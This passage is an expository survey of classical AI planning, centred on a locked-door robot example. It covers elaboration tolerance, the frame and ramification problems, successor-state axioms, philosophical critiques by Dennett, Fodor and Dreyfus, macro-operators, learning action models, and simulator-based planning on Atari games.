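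An action schema builds in the same assumption more rigidly, since by definition the action succeeds whenever its listed preconditions hold. For example, Shakey's operator for going through a door didn't require the door to be open, so a plan could include going through a closed door.

### Elaboration tolerance

McCarthy later considered how easily an author can correct such omissions. In *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003), he defines the term as the ability to accept changes to a representation of some facts "without having to start all over". He first tried to treat the idea systematically in *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance* (1988).

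McCarthy's tests were variants of the river puzzle that a person can understand from a sentence or two. In one, each bank has an oar. One person can cross with a single oar, but two people need both. Amarel's triples cannot express this because they don't include the oars. Adding them would require new states, a precondition for rowing, and an action for picking up an oar. In another variant, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water and so needs no seat in the boat. McCarthy showed how to fit this into a logical version by rewriting the formula for the boat's capacity so that it doesn't count Jesus. He called this "education by brain surgery" because it depends on knowing the exact form of the old formula. He wanted people to be able to add a sentence without changing the rest.

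The ramming schema from the locked-door example does fairly well by that standard. It is a single addition that leaves the other schemas unchanged, but it changes what "door unlocked" means.

McCarthy admitted that he did not know how to write a version of the puzzle that tolerated even most of his variants. *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation* (Gustafsson and Kvarnström, 2003) addresses 19 of them using a method from programming that groups objects into classes and lets a new class inherit the properties of an old one. In the running example, a tank with water flowing in or out is a special kind of tank, so the modeler adds only what is different about it. Each class still contains exactly the objects that the modeler declares, and all of them exist throughout. Inheritance makes a closed model easier to extend, but the program does not extend it by itself.

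### Planning with incomplete information

Some planners allow for incomplete information instead of assuming that every unlisted fact is false. They keep track of a set of possible states rather than a single state. If the truth value of one atom is unknown, the set has two members, and with k unknown atoms it can have up to 2ᵏ.

Suppose the robot has the key in room 1 but doesn't know whether the door is locked. Picking up the key, unlocking the door and going through works in either case, so the robot can carry out this plan without checking. The author could also add a sensing action, "look at the door", which changes nothing in the room but tells the robot whether the door is locked. The plan can then branch after the robot looks. If the door is unlocked, the robot goes straight through, and otherwise it uses the key. This takes two steps in the first case and four in the second. If there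 is no key, the branch for an unlocked door still succeeds, but the branch for a locked one has no solution. The planner can now leave a fact open until the robot looks, but it still can't include ramming the door in a plan.

An author can also choose which facts to leave open. Gustafsson and Kvarnström describe a turkey that hides when it hears a noise, unless it is deaf. The only two actions are loading a gun, which makes a noise, and then firing it. The description leaves open whether the turkey is deaf, so either it is deaf, doesn't hide and gets shot, or it can hear, hides and survives. Noise, by contrast, is false by default whenever nothing is making it.

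A planner can leave a fact open without giving the robot a way to settle it. STRIPS could leave facts open because it did not count unproved formulas as false. But Fikes and Nilsson note that when its execution monitor couldn't determine whether a condition for the rest of the plan held, it never gathered more sensor data to find out.

Sensing mainly relaxes the closure of facts. It can also partly relax the closure of objects if the author writes an action that returns names. For instance, a program that lists the files in a folder may find files that nobody specified in advance, but it will treat them only as files and can do with them only what its other schemas allow. Sensing does not relax the closure of actions, since the robot can look at the door only if the author has written a schema for looking.

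## The frame problem and what its solutions assume

The transition rule for the locked door carries every unlisted atom over to the next state, so the box is still in room 1 after the robot goes to room 2. A planner that works purely by logical proof has no such rule, so it has to prove that the box stayed where it was. McCarthy and Hayes found in 1969 that such proofs need far more premises than anyone would naturally write down, and they called this the frame problem.

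### A telephone call

Their example is a plan to talk to someone by looking up the person's number in the telephone book and then dialling it. They wrote seven premises. The caller has a telephone book, and it lists the other person. Anyone who has the book and looks up a listed person then knows the number. If the other person is at home and the caller has a telephone, dialling the right number starts a conversation. The last three premises are that the other person is at home, that a certain object is a telephone, and that the caller has it, but the seven premises together do not imply that the plan works.

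The gap comes from how their notation, the situation calculus, handles time. Each fact that can change, called a fluent, must be stated for a particular situation. "The caller has a telephone at the start" and "the caller has a telephone after looking up the number" are separate statements, and neither implies the other. Dialling requires the later one, but the premises contain only the earlier one. Nothing in the premises rules out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear or causes the other person to leave the house.

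McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding two conditions to the premise about looking up numbers: the caller still has whatever he had before, and the other person is still wherever she was. They called these additions "quite ad hoc". Formulas like these, which state that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, are now called frame axioms. McCarthy and Hayes warned that n actions and m fluents might require mn of them.

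Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, adds that these axioms are implausible as well as numerous. In real life, the other person may leave home while the caller reads the directory, so the frame axiom is safe only if nobody else acts in the meantime.

### Fifty-eight things that stay the same

The locked-door problem has ten ground actions and eight atoms, which make 80 action-atom pairs. Picking up the key changes two atoms, dropping it two, unlocking one, going two and pushing four. Each schema has two ground actions, so there are 2 × (2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 4) = 22 changes. In the other 58 pairs, the action leaves the atom unchanged, and a planner that relies on proof needs a premise for each.

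Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, gives a higher worst case of about 2 × A × F axioms for A actions and F fluents, because he writes one axiom for a true fact staying true and another for a false fact staying false. On that count, the 58 pairs could need 116 axioms.

The proof that the three-step plan works uses only two of the 58 premises. The first is that picking up the key leaves the robot in room 1, so it can unlock the door there. The second is that unlocking the door also leaves it in room 1, so it can go through. But other plans need other premises, and the person writing the premises doesn't know in advance which plans the planner will consider.

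Each addition to the model makes the list longer. An atom for the colour of the box, which none of the actions affects, would add ten statements of non-change. The ramming schema would add 14, because it has two ground actions and each leaves seven of the eight atoms unchanged. In Bylander's table of a hundred blocks, the 10,100 atoms and 990,000 actions form about ten billion action-atom pairs. Fewer than four million of these involve a change, since moving a block alters at most four atoms. A formula with variables can cover many pairs at once, but whoever writes it still has to think of every combination of action and kind of fact.

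Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which is the effort of specifying what actions leave unchanged, from the inferential frame problem, which is the effort of computing it. A program with a very compact set of axioms may still have to carry each fact forward separately through every step of a plan.

### Taking actions out of logic

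McCarthy and Hayes sketched one remedy themselves, and the problem's name comes from it. Their remedy attaches a set of fluents to a "frame" and describes each action by the fluents it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". They modelled this on assignment in the programming language ALGOL. Assigning a new value to one variable leaves the others alone, and the programmer doesn't have to add a line about each.

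STRIPS works in much the same way. It uses logic only within a single state and produces the next state by editing the current description, so it needs no frame axioms and does no computation for facts that persist. Drew McDermott later called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, according to AI researcher Murray Shanahan's entry *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

STRIPS leaves the program unable to reason about persistence. It works forward from a description and cannot infer what must have happened earlier. Thielscher's running example requires this kind of inference. A man pours milk into his aunt's tea, she drinks it, and she dies of poisoning. The tea was not poisoned beforehand, so the milk must have been. To reach this conclusion, a program must establish, among other things, that the aunt was still alive after the milk went in. Researchers who wanted programs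 to handle such cases, or to plan with incomplete information, kept looking for a solution within logic.

### Minimising change

Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so a program could assume that a fact persists unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Ordinary logic can't express it because the list of exceptions is open-ended. For example, moving an object doesn't change its colour unless the object ends up in a pot of paint. Since someone may later think of another exception, expressing the law requires nonmonotonic reasoning.

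Circumscription, McCarthy's rule for concluding that the river has no bridge, is one form of nonmonotonic reasoning. The programmer writes an axiom saying that a fact true before an action is still true afterwards unless the action is an exception for that fact. Circumscription then allows no more exceptions than the premises require. More exactly, it compares all the courses of events that fit the premises and rules out any whose exceptions include all of another's and at least one more.

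Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 that this can fail in a story with only three actions, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person who is alive at the start. Besides the law of inertia, there are three premises:

- The person is alive at the start.
- After loading, the gun is loaded.
- Firing a loaded gun is an exception for "alive", and the person is dead afterwards.

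There is no premise about waiting because waiting is not supposed to do anything. Two courses of events survive the comparison.

| | After loading | After waiting | After firing | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | firing, for "alive" |
| Unexpected | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | waiting, for "loaded" |

At least one exception is unavoidable. If waiting is not an exception for "loaded", the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and firing it is an exception for "alive". Each course of events in the table has a single exception, but the exceptions are different, so neither course counts as simpler than the other. The program can only draw conclusions that hold in both, so it cannot conclude that the person dies.

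The method does reject some absurd stories, such as one in which the person dies during the wait while the gun stays loaded. In that story, waiting is an exception for "alive", and so is firing the loaded gun, which counts as one even if the target is already dead. The expected story has only the second exception, so the program ranks it higher.

The gun can unload itself because the comparison ignores causes. The premises explain the death but not the unloading, yet the comparison treats both simply as exceptions. Other nonmonotonic logics have a similar difficulty. In default logic, one set of premises can support several complete sets of conclusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* explains that the logic itself provides no way to choose among them.

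A description of the locked door written this way has the same weakness. Suppose the plan is for the robot to pick up the key, unlock the door, drop the key and go to room 2. In the unexpected version, the door locks itself while the robot is dropping the key, and the robot stays in room 1. This adds an exception for "door unlocked" but avoids the one for "robot in room 1" that going through the door would create, so the program cannot prove that the robot gets through.

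### Listing what can cause a change

Schubert instead writes down, for each kind of change, which actions could have produced it. For instance, if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down or dropped it. He calls such a statement an explanation-closure axiom and credits Andrew Haas with proposing the same kind of axiom in 1987.

Suppose the robot is holding an object B and walks across the room. If it were no longer holding B afterward, then by the axiom the walk would have been an act of putting B down or dropping it. But walking, putting down and dropping are three different actions, so the robot is still holding B. The proof uses only ordinary logic, without defaults, and one axiom about holding replaces a separate frame axiom for every action that does not affect holding.

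This also settles the Yale shooting problem. An axiom can state that a gun stops being loaded only if someone unloads it or fires it. Waiting is neither, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and the person dies.

Schubert claims that a natural set of closure axioms is about as long as the list of effects, because few actions change any given fluent. He calls his argument intuitive and empirical. Closure axioms would save nothing in a world where every action changed almost every fluent.

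Schubert's axioms also allow a program to leave an outcome undecided. In one of his examples, the robot drops an object that may or may not be fragile. Under his axioms, fragile objects break when dropped, and nothing breaks unless the robot drops it. A program can't infer from these two axioms whether the object broke, which is correct, because it hasn't been told whether the object was fragile. A program that minimises change would infer that the object is intact, and therefore that it isn't fragile. The second axiom also lets a program infer an action from its effect. If the object was whole before some unknown action and is broken afterwards, the robot must have dropped it.

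In another example, a robot's goal is to be next to one window but not next to the window beside it. In a footnote, Schubert suggests imagining that the first window has its blinds drawn, the second does not, and a sniper is waiting across the street. The robot crosses the room to the first window. Because it wasn't next to the second window before, a default would allow the inference that it still isn't. Schubert's closure axiom for "next to" leaves open whether the robot is now next to the second window, unless the program has information that the two windows are far apart.

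Schubert confined these claims to worlds where known agents cause everything of interest, "free of booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes". Within such worlds, he could also justify the sleeping-dog strategy. He proved that, for a robot that handles objects without moving about, looking up the latest recorded fact about what it is holding gives the same answers as a full logical proof.

### The successor-state axiom for the door

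An author has to write Schubert's axioms by hand, but Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, showed how to generate them from the list of effects. According to *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996), the list has to be complete for this to work. Reiter's method produces a single formula for each fluent, called a successor-state axiom, which gives all the conditions under which the fluent is true after any action.

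The derivation for the door takes three steps. Let s be any situation, a any action, and do(a, s) the situation after a is carried out in s. The derivation omits the separate axioms about when each action is possible.

The first step collects the effects. Two ground actions make "door unlocked" true, and no action makes it false. In one formula:

if a = unlock(room 1) or a = unlock(room 2), then unlocked(do(a, s))

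In the second step, the author assumes that the listed actions are the only ways the fluent can change. If the door was locked in s and is unlocked in do(a, s), then a was unlock(room 1) or unlock(room 2). Since no listed action locks the door, a door that is unlocked in s stays unlocked in do(a, s).

The third step combines these statements:

unlocked(do(a, s)) ↔ a = unlock(room 1) ∨ a = unlock(room 2) ∨ unlocked(s)

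The symbol ↔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or". So the door is unlocked after an action a if and only if a was an unlocking action or the door was already unlocked. The right side implies the left because an unlocking action leaves the door unlocked, by the first step, and an unlocked door stays unlocked, by the second. For the other direction, suppose the door is unlocked after a. Either it was unlocked before, or it has just changed, in which case a was an unlocking action.

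Most fluents can also become false. The robot is holding the key after an action if and only if the action was picking up the key, or the robot was already holding it and the action was not dropping it. For a fluent F in general:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺ ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻)

Here γ⁺ is the condition under which a makes F true, γ⁻ is the condition under which a makes F false, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The conditions can depend on the situation as well as the action. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) gives an example in which an object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it.

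Reiter's general formula has the same form as the STRIPS transition rule, with γ⁺ corresponding to the add list and γ⁻ to the delete list. STRIPS groups this information by action, while Reiter groups it by fluent. Thielscher shows that the logical axioms can also be grouped by action, so that each axiom states everything one action changes.

With Reiter's method, the locked door needs eight successor-state axioms, one for each atom, and ten axioms specifying when the ground actions are possible. Soutchanski's formula for explicit frame axioms gives a worst case of 2 × 10 × 8 = 160. Reiter's method also needs axioms specifying that actions with different names are different actions, as in Schubert's proof about walking. The eight successor-state axioms cover the 22 changes, and the 58 cases of non-change all follow without being written out. Brachman and Levesque describe the closure statements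 behind such axioms as "disguised versions of frame axioms". For example, "only unlocking can unlock a locked door" implies that a locked door stays locked after any other action.

### What the axiom implies about ramming

The axiom is short because its variable a stands for any action, including ones the author never considered. If the robot rams the door with the box, and ramming is neither unlock(room 1) nor unlock(room 2), the axiom implies that a locked door is still locked afterwards. It implies the same if the robot takes the door off its hinges or asks someone on the other side to open it.

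The other methods deal with ramming differently.

| Method | After the robot rams the locked door | If the author adds that ramming opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame axioms for the ten listed actions | nothing follows about the door | the planner can use the new fact |
| STRIPS | the planner has no operator with which to compute a result | the author adds a schema, and the planner can use it |
| Minimising change | the door is still locked, by default | the program withdraws its earlier conclusion |
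| Successor-state axiom | the door is still locked, as a theorem | the premises contradict each other until the author rebuilds the axiom |

The author can easily rebuild the axiom by adding ramming to the list of effects and repeating the derivation, which puts "or a is a ramming action" on the right-hand side. But somebody has to notice that ramming was missing, and nothing in the axiom shows that it was.

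None of the four methods lets the robot plan to ram the door in the keyless room as the model stands. The model excludes ramming because it lists no effect for it, so the frame problem is not what limits the robot's means. The frame problem concerns what stays the same, and writing out all 58 statements of non-change by hand would not make ramming available. Reiter's completeness assumption goes further and treats any unlisted effect as one that doesn't occur.

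That difference would affect whether a robot experiments. Frame axioms alone leave the result of ramming unknown, so a robot that can represent the action has a reason to try it. If the robot also has the successor-state axiom, it can prove in advance that trying would be pointless.

The researchers who developed these methods acknowledge the assumption. Thielscher introduces successor-state axioms "on the assumption that a fixed, finite set of actions is considered relevant". Brachman and Levesque list "only known actions" among the limitations of the calculus, which excludes hidden events and actions by agents outside the model. Soutchanski says that Reiter's method solves the frame problem only "sometimes", when actions happen one at a time, have definite results and have no unlisted side effects.

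### Side effects

The frame problem is how to avoid writing down everything that an action leaves unchanged. It can also be hard to list everything that an action changes, and side effects often go unlisted. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. Working out such indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

In *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, Lin (2003) argues that listing every effect of every action is "difficult if not impossible" in complex domains. His example is a large C program, where changing the value of one pointer may change the values of many others. The principle that pointers to the same memory location always have the same value is simple, but the full list of its consequences may be very long.

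It is easier to write the principle once and let the program work out the consequences. One of Lin's rules is that a package inside a truck is wherever the truck is, so whoever writes a driving action has to mention only the truck. In Lin's version of the blocks world, the only effect written for stacking block x on block y is that x is on y. The program deletes the fact that x is on the table by applying a rule that a block on another block isn't on the table.

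In the locked-door model, the key in the robot's hand has no separate location to update when the robot moves. If the robot could put the key in the box, pushing the box to room 2 would also have to move the key. The model would then need either another effect in the push action or a general rule that things in a box move with it. With the general rule, the planner would have a new way to get the key into room 2 without a new action. Such rules can add to what the listed actions achieve, but the robot still can't use an action that isn't on the list.

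General rules also complicate persistence. In Schubert's example, a robot picks up a blue box with a cup inside and walks away, while a doormat lies elsewhere. The program should conclude that the box is still blue, the doormat hasn't moved and the cup has. To support these conclusions, Schubert defines what it means for one object to carry another, and adds that an object other than the robot changes place only if the robot walks while carrying it. The program must also establish that the cup stayed inside when the robot picked up the box. If there is also a video camera where the robot was standing, the program can't determine whether the camera moved, because it might be attached to the robot.

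Minimising change also handles indirect effects badly. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, describes a power plant in which a pump fills a tank-like header with water. Under one rule, water enters the header if the power supply works, the pump works and the pump is on. When someone turns on the pump, three outcomes involve equally minimal changes: water enters the header, the power supply breaks, or the pump breaks. All three satisfy the rule, because it also holds when the power supply or the pump is broken.

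People choose the first outcome because they take the rule's conditions to cause its result. McIlraith builds this causal reading into her method. A rule can change only the fact in its "then" part, so turning on the pump can make water flow but can't break the power supply. Her procedure turns the effects and rules into successor-state axioms, if the rules are not circular. Lin's system does something similar and can also produce add and delete lists for a STRIPS-like planner. Both still require the author to supply every direct effect and rule.

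### Three robots and a bomb

Philosophers took the frame problem to be the broader question of how anyone knows which of their many beliefs to reconsider when something happens. Daniel Dennett illustrated this in his essay *Cognitive Wheels* with three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb are on the same wagon.

The robot R1 pulls the wagon out of the room and is blown up. It knew the bomb was on the wagon but did not infer that the bomb would come too. Its designers then build R1D1, which works out the consequences of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Next they build R2D1, which separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its time runs out while it is still identifying the thousands it should ignore.

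R1 has a ramification problem, and it needed only a rule that objects on a wagon move with the wagon. R1D1 wastes time proving that things stay the same, which the sleeping-dog strategy makes unnecessary. R2D1's problem is harder to solve, because it must disregard irrelevant facts without first examining each one for relevance.

The STRIPS planner at the locked door avoids this difficulty because its author decided what was relevant when choosing the atoms. There are only eight, and each action's lists name the ones that matter to it. The choice was reasonable for the original five schemas. But the weight of the box and the strength of the hinges affect whether ramming would work, and no atom describes either, so the planner could never discover that they are relevant.

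### Can relevance be written down?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone could make such decisions in advance for a human-like intelligence. He compared everyday reasoning with science, where a fact from one field can unexpectedly help confirm a theory in another. He argued that there is likewise no prior limit on which facts might bear on the consequences of an action. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly defines the epistemological frame problem as the question of how language-like representations can capture relevance when it is open-ended and depends on context.

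Computers can search enormous collections of facts very quickly, but this doesn't answer Fodor's question of how a system could work out what matters to the task at hand. Shanahan's example is a web search for "banana" and "mandolin", which almost instantly finds every page that mentions both. Someone has already chosen those two words, and Fodor is asking how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant in the first place.

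Another response is to write rules for what is relevant in each context. If the robot takes down the cup to make tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that it can now reach the shelf underneath. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued that this leads to a regress. To apply the rules, the robot has to recognise which context it is in. To do that, it must pick out the relevant features of the situation, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context, which it also has to recognise.

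Classical AI researchers can reply that the regress ends, and that enough rules will cover the contexts that matter. Their critics answer that AI's successes with such rules came in narrow domains such as chess, where the possibly relevant facts were fixed in advance. The locked-door problem is an extreme example of such a domain.

### Fridgeons

Fodor also questioned the law of inertia, which relies on the observation that most actions leave most things unchanged. He argued that whether this is true depends on how one describes the world. He invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists at a time when his fridge is switched on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a simple action changes an astronomical number of facts.

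Fridgeons are easy enough to represent. Shanahan points out that a short formula can state how turning the fridge on and off affects them all. The locked-door model could likewise include a property that every brick in the building has whenever the door is locked. Unlocking the door would change that property for every brick, but one rule would cover all the changes. Fodor's argument is about what justifies the law of inertia. The law seems reasonable for properties such as colour and position and absurd for fridgeons, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

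Nelson Goodman had raised a similar problem about learning from experience. He defined "grue" so that it applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". In both problems, the reasoning works only with a suitable choice of properties.

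In practice, whoever writes a planning model makes that choice. Schubert says in a footnote that Fodor seems to want an effective procedure for arriving at the right vocabulary through an agent's dealings with the world, and that most AI researchers take a more practical view. That seems a fair description of engineering, but it leaves the robot dependent on the vocabulary its designer provides.

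### How serious the wider problem is

McDermott replied to the philosophers that people don't foresee all the consequences of their actions either. A novice chess player can see the whole board and know all the rules, yet still miss the threat that will lose the game. If people can stop reasoning early and sometimes be wrong, machines should be allowed to as well. This argument belongs to bounded rationality, the wider view that a reasoner should be judged by how well it uses its limited time and computing power.

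The reply works against anyone who demands that a robot check every belief before it acts. Fodor answered that the reply doesn't explain where to stop checking. People usually stop in roughly the right place, remembering the bomb on the wagon and ignoring the colour of the walls, and their occasional failures don't explain how they do this. Making R2D1 act after ten seconds would save it only if it had considered the bomb by then.

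Dreyfus and other philosophers influenced by Martin Heidegger blamed the frame problem on the assumption that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like descriptions. Michael Wheeler saw a better model in Rodney Brooks's robots of around 1990, which responded to their surroundings without consulting a stored description of the world. But Dreyfus wrote that such robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to fixed features of their environment. Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars suggested instead that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, each determining what is relevant in its own area, and that a shared "global workspace" combines their results.

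Shanahan considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Several logical methods now handle side effects, simultaneous actions, uncertain results and continuous change well enough for research in logic-based AI. He thinks the epistemological problem still threatens the view that the mind works by computing over sentence-like representations. Engineers who only want a useful program can ignore this problem, and the logical version does not come up in the daily work of researchers who don't use such representations. But some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for neural networks too.

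## Attempts to widen a hand-written model

Solving the frame problem does not give the robot in the keyless room a new way through the door, because the model lacks an action for it. Researchers have tried several ways to get more out of a planning model than its author put in. Some only help the planner find plans that the model already allowed. Others enlarge the reachable set, which requires a source for the additional actions or effects.

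### Macro-operators

The most cautious change is to reuse old plans. In 1972 Fikes and colleagues extended STRIPS so that it saved each plan as a macro-operator, a sequence of operators that the program could later select as a unit. For a locked door, the plan "pick up the key, unlock the door, go through" would become one macro-operator.

A saved plan is of little use if it works for only one box and one door, so STRIPS replaced the names in it with variables. In one example, the robot goes from room 1 into room 2 and pushes a box back into room 1. Using one variable per name would be too strict, because the box would have to end up in the room where the robot started. STRIPS therefore used a separate variable for each occurrence of a name in the facts the plan relied on. It then redid the proofs of the preconditions and merged only the variables that the proofs required to be equal. In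 the resulting macro, the robot enters an adjacent room and pushes a box from there into any room next to that one.

A macro of this kind adds no reachable states, because it has the same result as applying its operators one at a time, which the planner could already do. Any plan with macros can therefore be expanded into a longer plan without them. The door macro puts state 5 one step from the start instead of three, but the reachable set still has 14 states. Without the key, the macro cannot be applied, and the reachable set still has only one state.

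This argument assumes that the macro predicts the same result as its parts, which can be false if the plan is generalised carelessly. Fikes and colleagues considered a plan that pushes two boxes to different places. If the program filled both blanks with the same box, the macro would predict that the box was in two places at once. They fixed this by making the first box's final position conditional on the two boxes being different. When STRIPS used a macro in a new plan, it also applied the operators inside it one by one, each with its own add and delete lists.

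STRIPS was tested on five problems in a model of seven rooms and eight doors. The fourth problem, pushing three boxes together, took 14 minutes 9 seconds without macros and 4 minutes 37 seconds with them, and the search tree shrank from 51 nodes to 9. The fifth needed eleven steps. STRIPS could not solve it without macros, but with them it found a plan in 5 minutes 49 seconds, then took almost three and a half minutes to turn that plan into a new macro. The existing actions already allowed that plan, so the macros changed only which plans the planner could find by searching. They didn't add to the robot's abilities either, and Shakey still had no routine for opening a door, which was one of the eleven steps.

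### Learning what actions do

Fikes and colleagues also described a kind of learning they had not built. If an operator consistently failed to produce one of its listed effects, the system could take the effect off the list, add a precondition that limits the operator to cases where it works, or change the routine that moves the robot. They offered no algorithm for any of these changes, but they had corrected one operator by hand so that going through a door required the door to be open.

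A simple algorithm can work out an action's preconditions and effects from recordings of successful actions. Each recording contains the state before the action, the action's name and the state afterwards. The algorithm treats an atom's value as a precondition if the atom had that value before the action in every recording. It lists an atom as an effect if the atom changed in at least one recording.

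Suppose it has recordings of the robot going from room 1 to room 2, starting from states 3, 12 and 13 of the locked-door problem.

| Recordings so far | What the program requires for going to room 2 |
|---|---|
| state 3 | all eight atoms as they are in state 3 |
| states 3 and 12 | robot in room 1, robot not in room 2, key not in room 2, door unlocked |
| states 3, 12 and 13 | robot in room 1, robot not in room 2, door unlocked |

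After three recordings, the program has the two preconditions that the author wrote, plus a harmless one that the robot is not already in room 2. Before that, its requirements are too strict, but they are never too loose, because a real precondition holds in every successful recording and the program therefore never drops it. The predicted effects are also reliable. If the action sets an atom that never changed in the recordings, that atom must have had its final value beforehand every time, so the program requires that value. This assumes that the preconditions are simple conditions on the given atoms and that the action always has the same effects.

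Learning can enlarge the reachable set if the recordings include something that the author left out. Suppose a technician steers the robot by remote control in the keyless room, rams the door open with the box and labels the recording "ram". The program can write a ramming schema from this one recording, and the reachable set grows from one state to five, as it did when the author wrote the schema by hand. The learned schema doesn't apply when the key is in the room, because nobody has recorded that case. So it also prevents the planner from breaking down the door to save a step, but only until somebody records a ramming with the key present.

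The planner could not have produced that recording by itself, because it had no ramming action to put in a plan. The first attempt had to come from the technician or from a program that tries random motor commands.

### Inventing new atoms

Recordings can also conflict. Suppose ramming works with a heavy box but fails with a light one. None of the eight atoms describes weight, so two recordings may start from the same state and end differently. No preconditions built from those atoms can separate them.

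Predicate invention adds an atom to the vocabulary to account for such differences. The program could add an atom, q, that is true in the recordings where the door gave way. But q is useful for planning only if the program can determine whether it is true before the robot rams anything, for example from how hard the motors work when the robot pushes the box across the floor. Then q can become a precondition of ramming.

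A ninth atom, q, doubles the number of combinations from 256 to 512, but it does not by itself add to what the robot can reach. If the box is light, the reachable set shrinks, because the planner stops predicting that ramming will work. The set can grow if some other action affects q. For example, if the robot could load bricks into the box, the planner could now treat q as a subgoal and plan to load them. Choosing the atom is risky because, as with Goodman's "grue", the same recordings may fit several new atoms equally well, such as "the box is heavy" and "it is before noon".

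### Planning with simulators

A modeler can also replace the written effects with a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The planner can run the simulator as often as time allows, but cannot see the rules inside it.

In *Classical Planning with Simulators*, Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner (2015) used an emulator instead of a hand-written model to plan moves in 54 Atari 2600 video games. A state was the console's 128 bytes of memory, and the actions were the 18 possible joystick and button inputs. The games had no PDDL descriptions or stated goals, so ordinary classical planners could not play them. Before each move, the program tried out sequences of actions in the emulator and picked the one that earned the most points, counting later points slightly less. It then made only the first move of that sequence.

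Each search could simulate at most 150,000 new frames. Plain breadth-first search reached this limit after looking about a third of a second ahead, which is too short to score in many games. The main algorithm, IW(1), is a breadth-first search that keeps a state only if at least one byte has a value it has not had earlier in that search. There are 128 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the search keeps at most 32,768 states and, with 18 actions from each, generates at most 589,824. In practice, IW(1) often looked between 6 and 22 seconds ahead.

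Lipovetzky and colleagues compared IW(1) with UCT, then the leading planning method for these games. UCT samples many action sequences and concentrates on those that have scored well so far. The researchers also tested 2BFS, which alternates between exploring the most novel state and the one with the most points. Average scores in five of the games show how much the results varied.

| Game | Breadth-first | UCT | IW(1) | 2BFS |
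|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| Breakout | 1 | 364 | 384 | 772 |
| Space Invaders | 112 | 2,718 | 2,877 | 3,974 |
| Asterix | 2,136 | 290,700 | 153,400 | 77,200 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 540 |

IW(1) scored higher than UCT in 31 of the 54 games and lower in 19. The comparison is slightly uneven because the UCT and breadth-first scores came from an earlier study, and UCT could change its action every frame, while IW(1) could only every five frames.

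Freeway is the clearest example of how the search can limit a planner's performance. The player has to get a chicken across a ten-lane highway, which takes at least 240 frames of moving up. Random sampling almost never produces such a long run of upward moves, so UCT never scored, even though it had the same emulator and 18 actions as IW(1) and both could reach the far side with them.

Another weakness of the planners came from the description. They lost lives carelessly until only one was left, because losing a life did not lower their score. Lipovetzky and colleagues suggest that a penalty for each lost life would make several games much easier. This would change the planner's objective but not its search method.

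Later planners used the picture on the screen instead of the console's memory. *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (2019) lists scores for IW planning from the screen. In Asterix, with the same joystick, IW scored 1,350 with a planning horizon of half a second and 262,500 with a horizon of 32 seconds.

The Atari games had no written action models, so these results don't show how much a planner loses by doing without one. Francès, Ramírez and colleagues (2017), in *Purely Declarative Action Representations are Overrated*, measured this on 380 problems from two planning competitions, all of which had PDDL descriptions. Their planner had access to the atoms and the goal but could find out what an action did only by applying it. With an hour per problem, it solved 282. LAMA, a leading planner that uses preconditions and effects to guide its search, solved 264, and the best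 planner of that kind in the test solved 283.

The totals hide large differences between domains. In a bartending domain, LAMA solved 19 of the 20 problems and the simulation planner solved 9. In a maintenance domain, LAMA solved none and the simulation planner solved 16. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) partly explains why such searches do well. When the goal is a single atom, a search in most benchmark domains only has to track new combinations of at most two atoms, which keeps the number of states to examine manageable.

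All the planners that Francès and colleagues compared could reach the same states, because the simulation planner's black box computed the results of the same PDDL actions. Hiding the written effects therefore could not make any new plan possible. The experiment shows that a planner can often search well without these written effects, so modelers can describe actions in ways that are difficult in PDDL.

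Francès and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where each ghost moves to the neighbouring square closest to Pac-Man after every move by the player. A short procedure can compute this, but it is awkward to write as preconditions and effects. The bouncing ball in Pong is another example. Both games contain things that move on their own, which the original STRIPS assumptions ruled out. Because these movements follow a fixed rule, the simulator can include them in the result of the player's action.

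A simulator could allow more ways to open the locked door than the earlier methods. Its actions could be wheel speeds instead of named operations such as "push", and it could calculate the force of the box on the door and the strength of the lock. A search might then find ramming, although nobody had listed it as an action. But this depends on what the programmer put into the simulator. If the program treats a locked door as part of the wall, the door will stay shut however hard the robot hits it. An Atari emulator avoids this difficulty because it runs the game itself, but nobody has a program that runs the real room. A neural network trained to predict the results of actions can replace the simulator, but its errors then depend on the training data.

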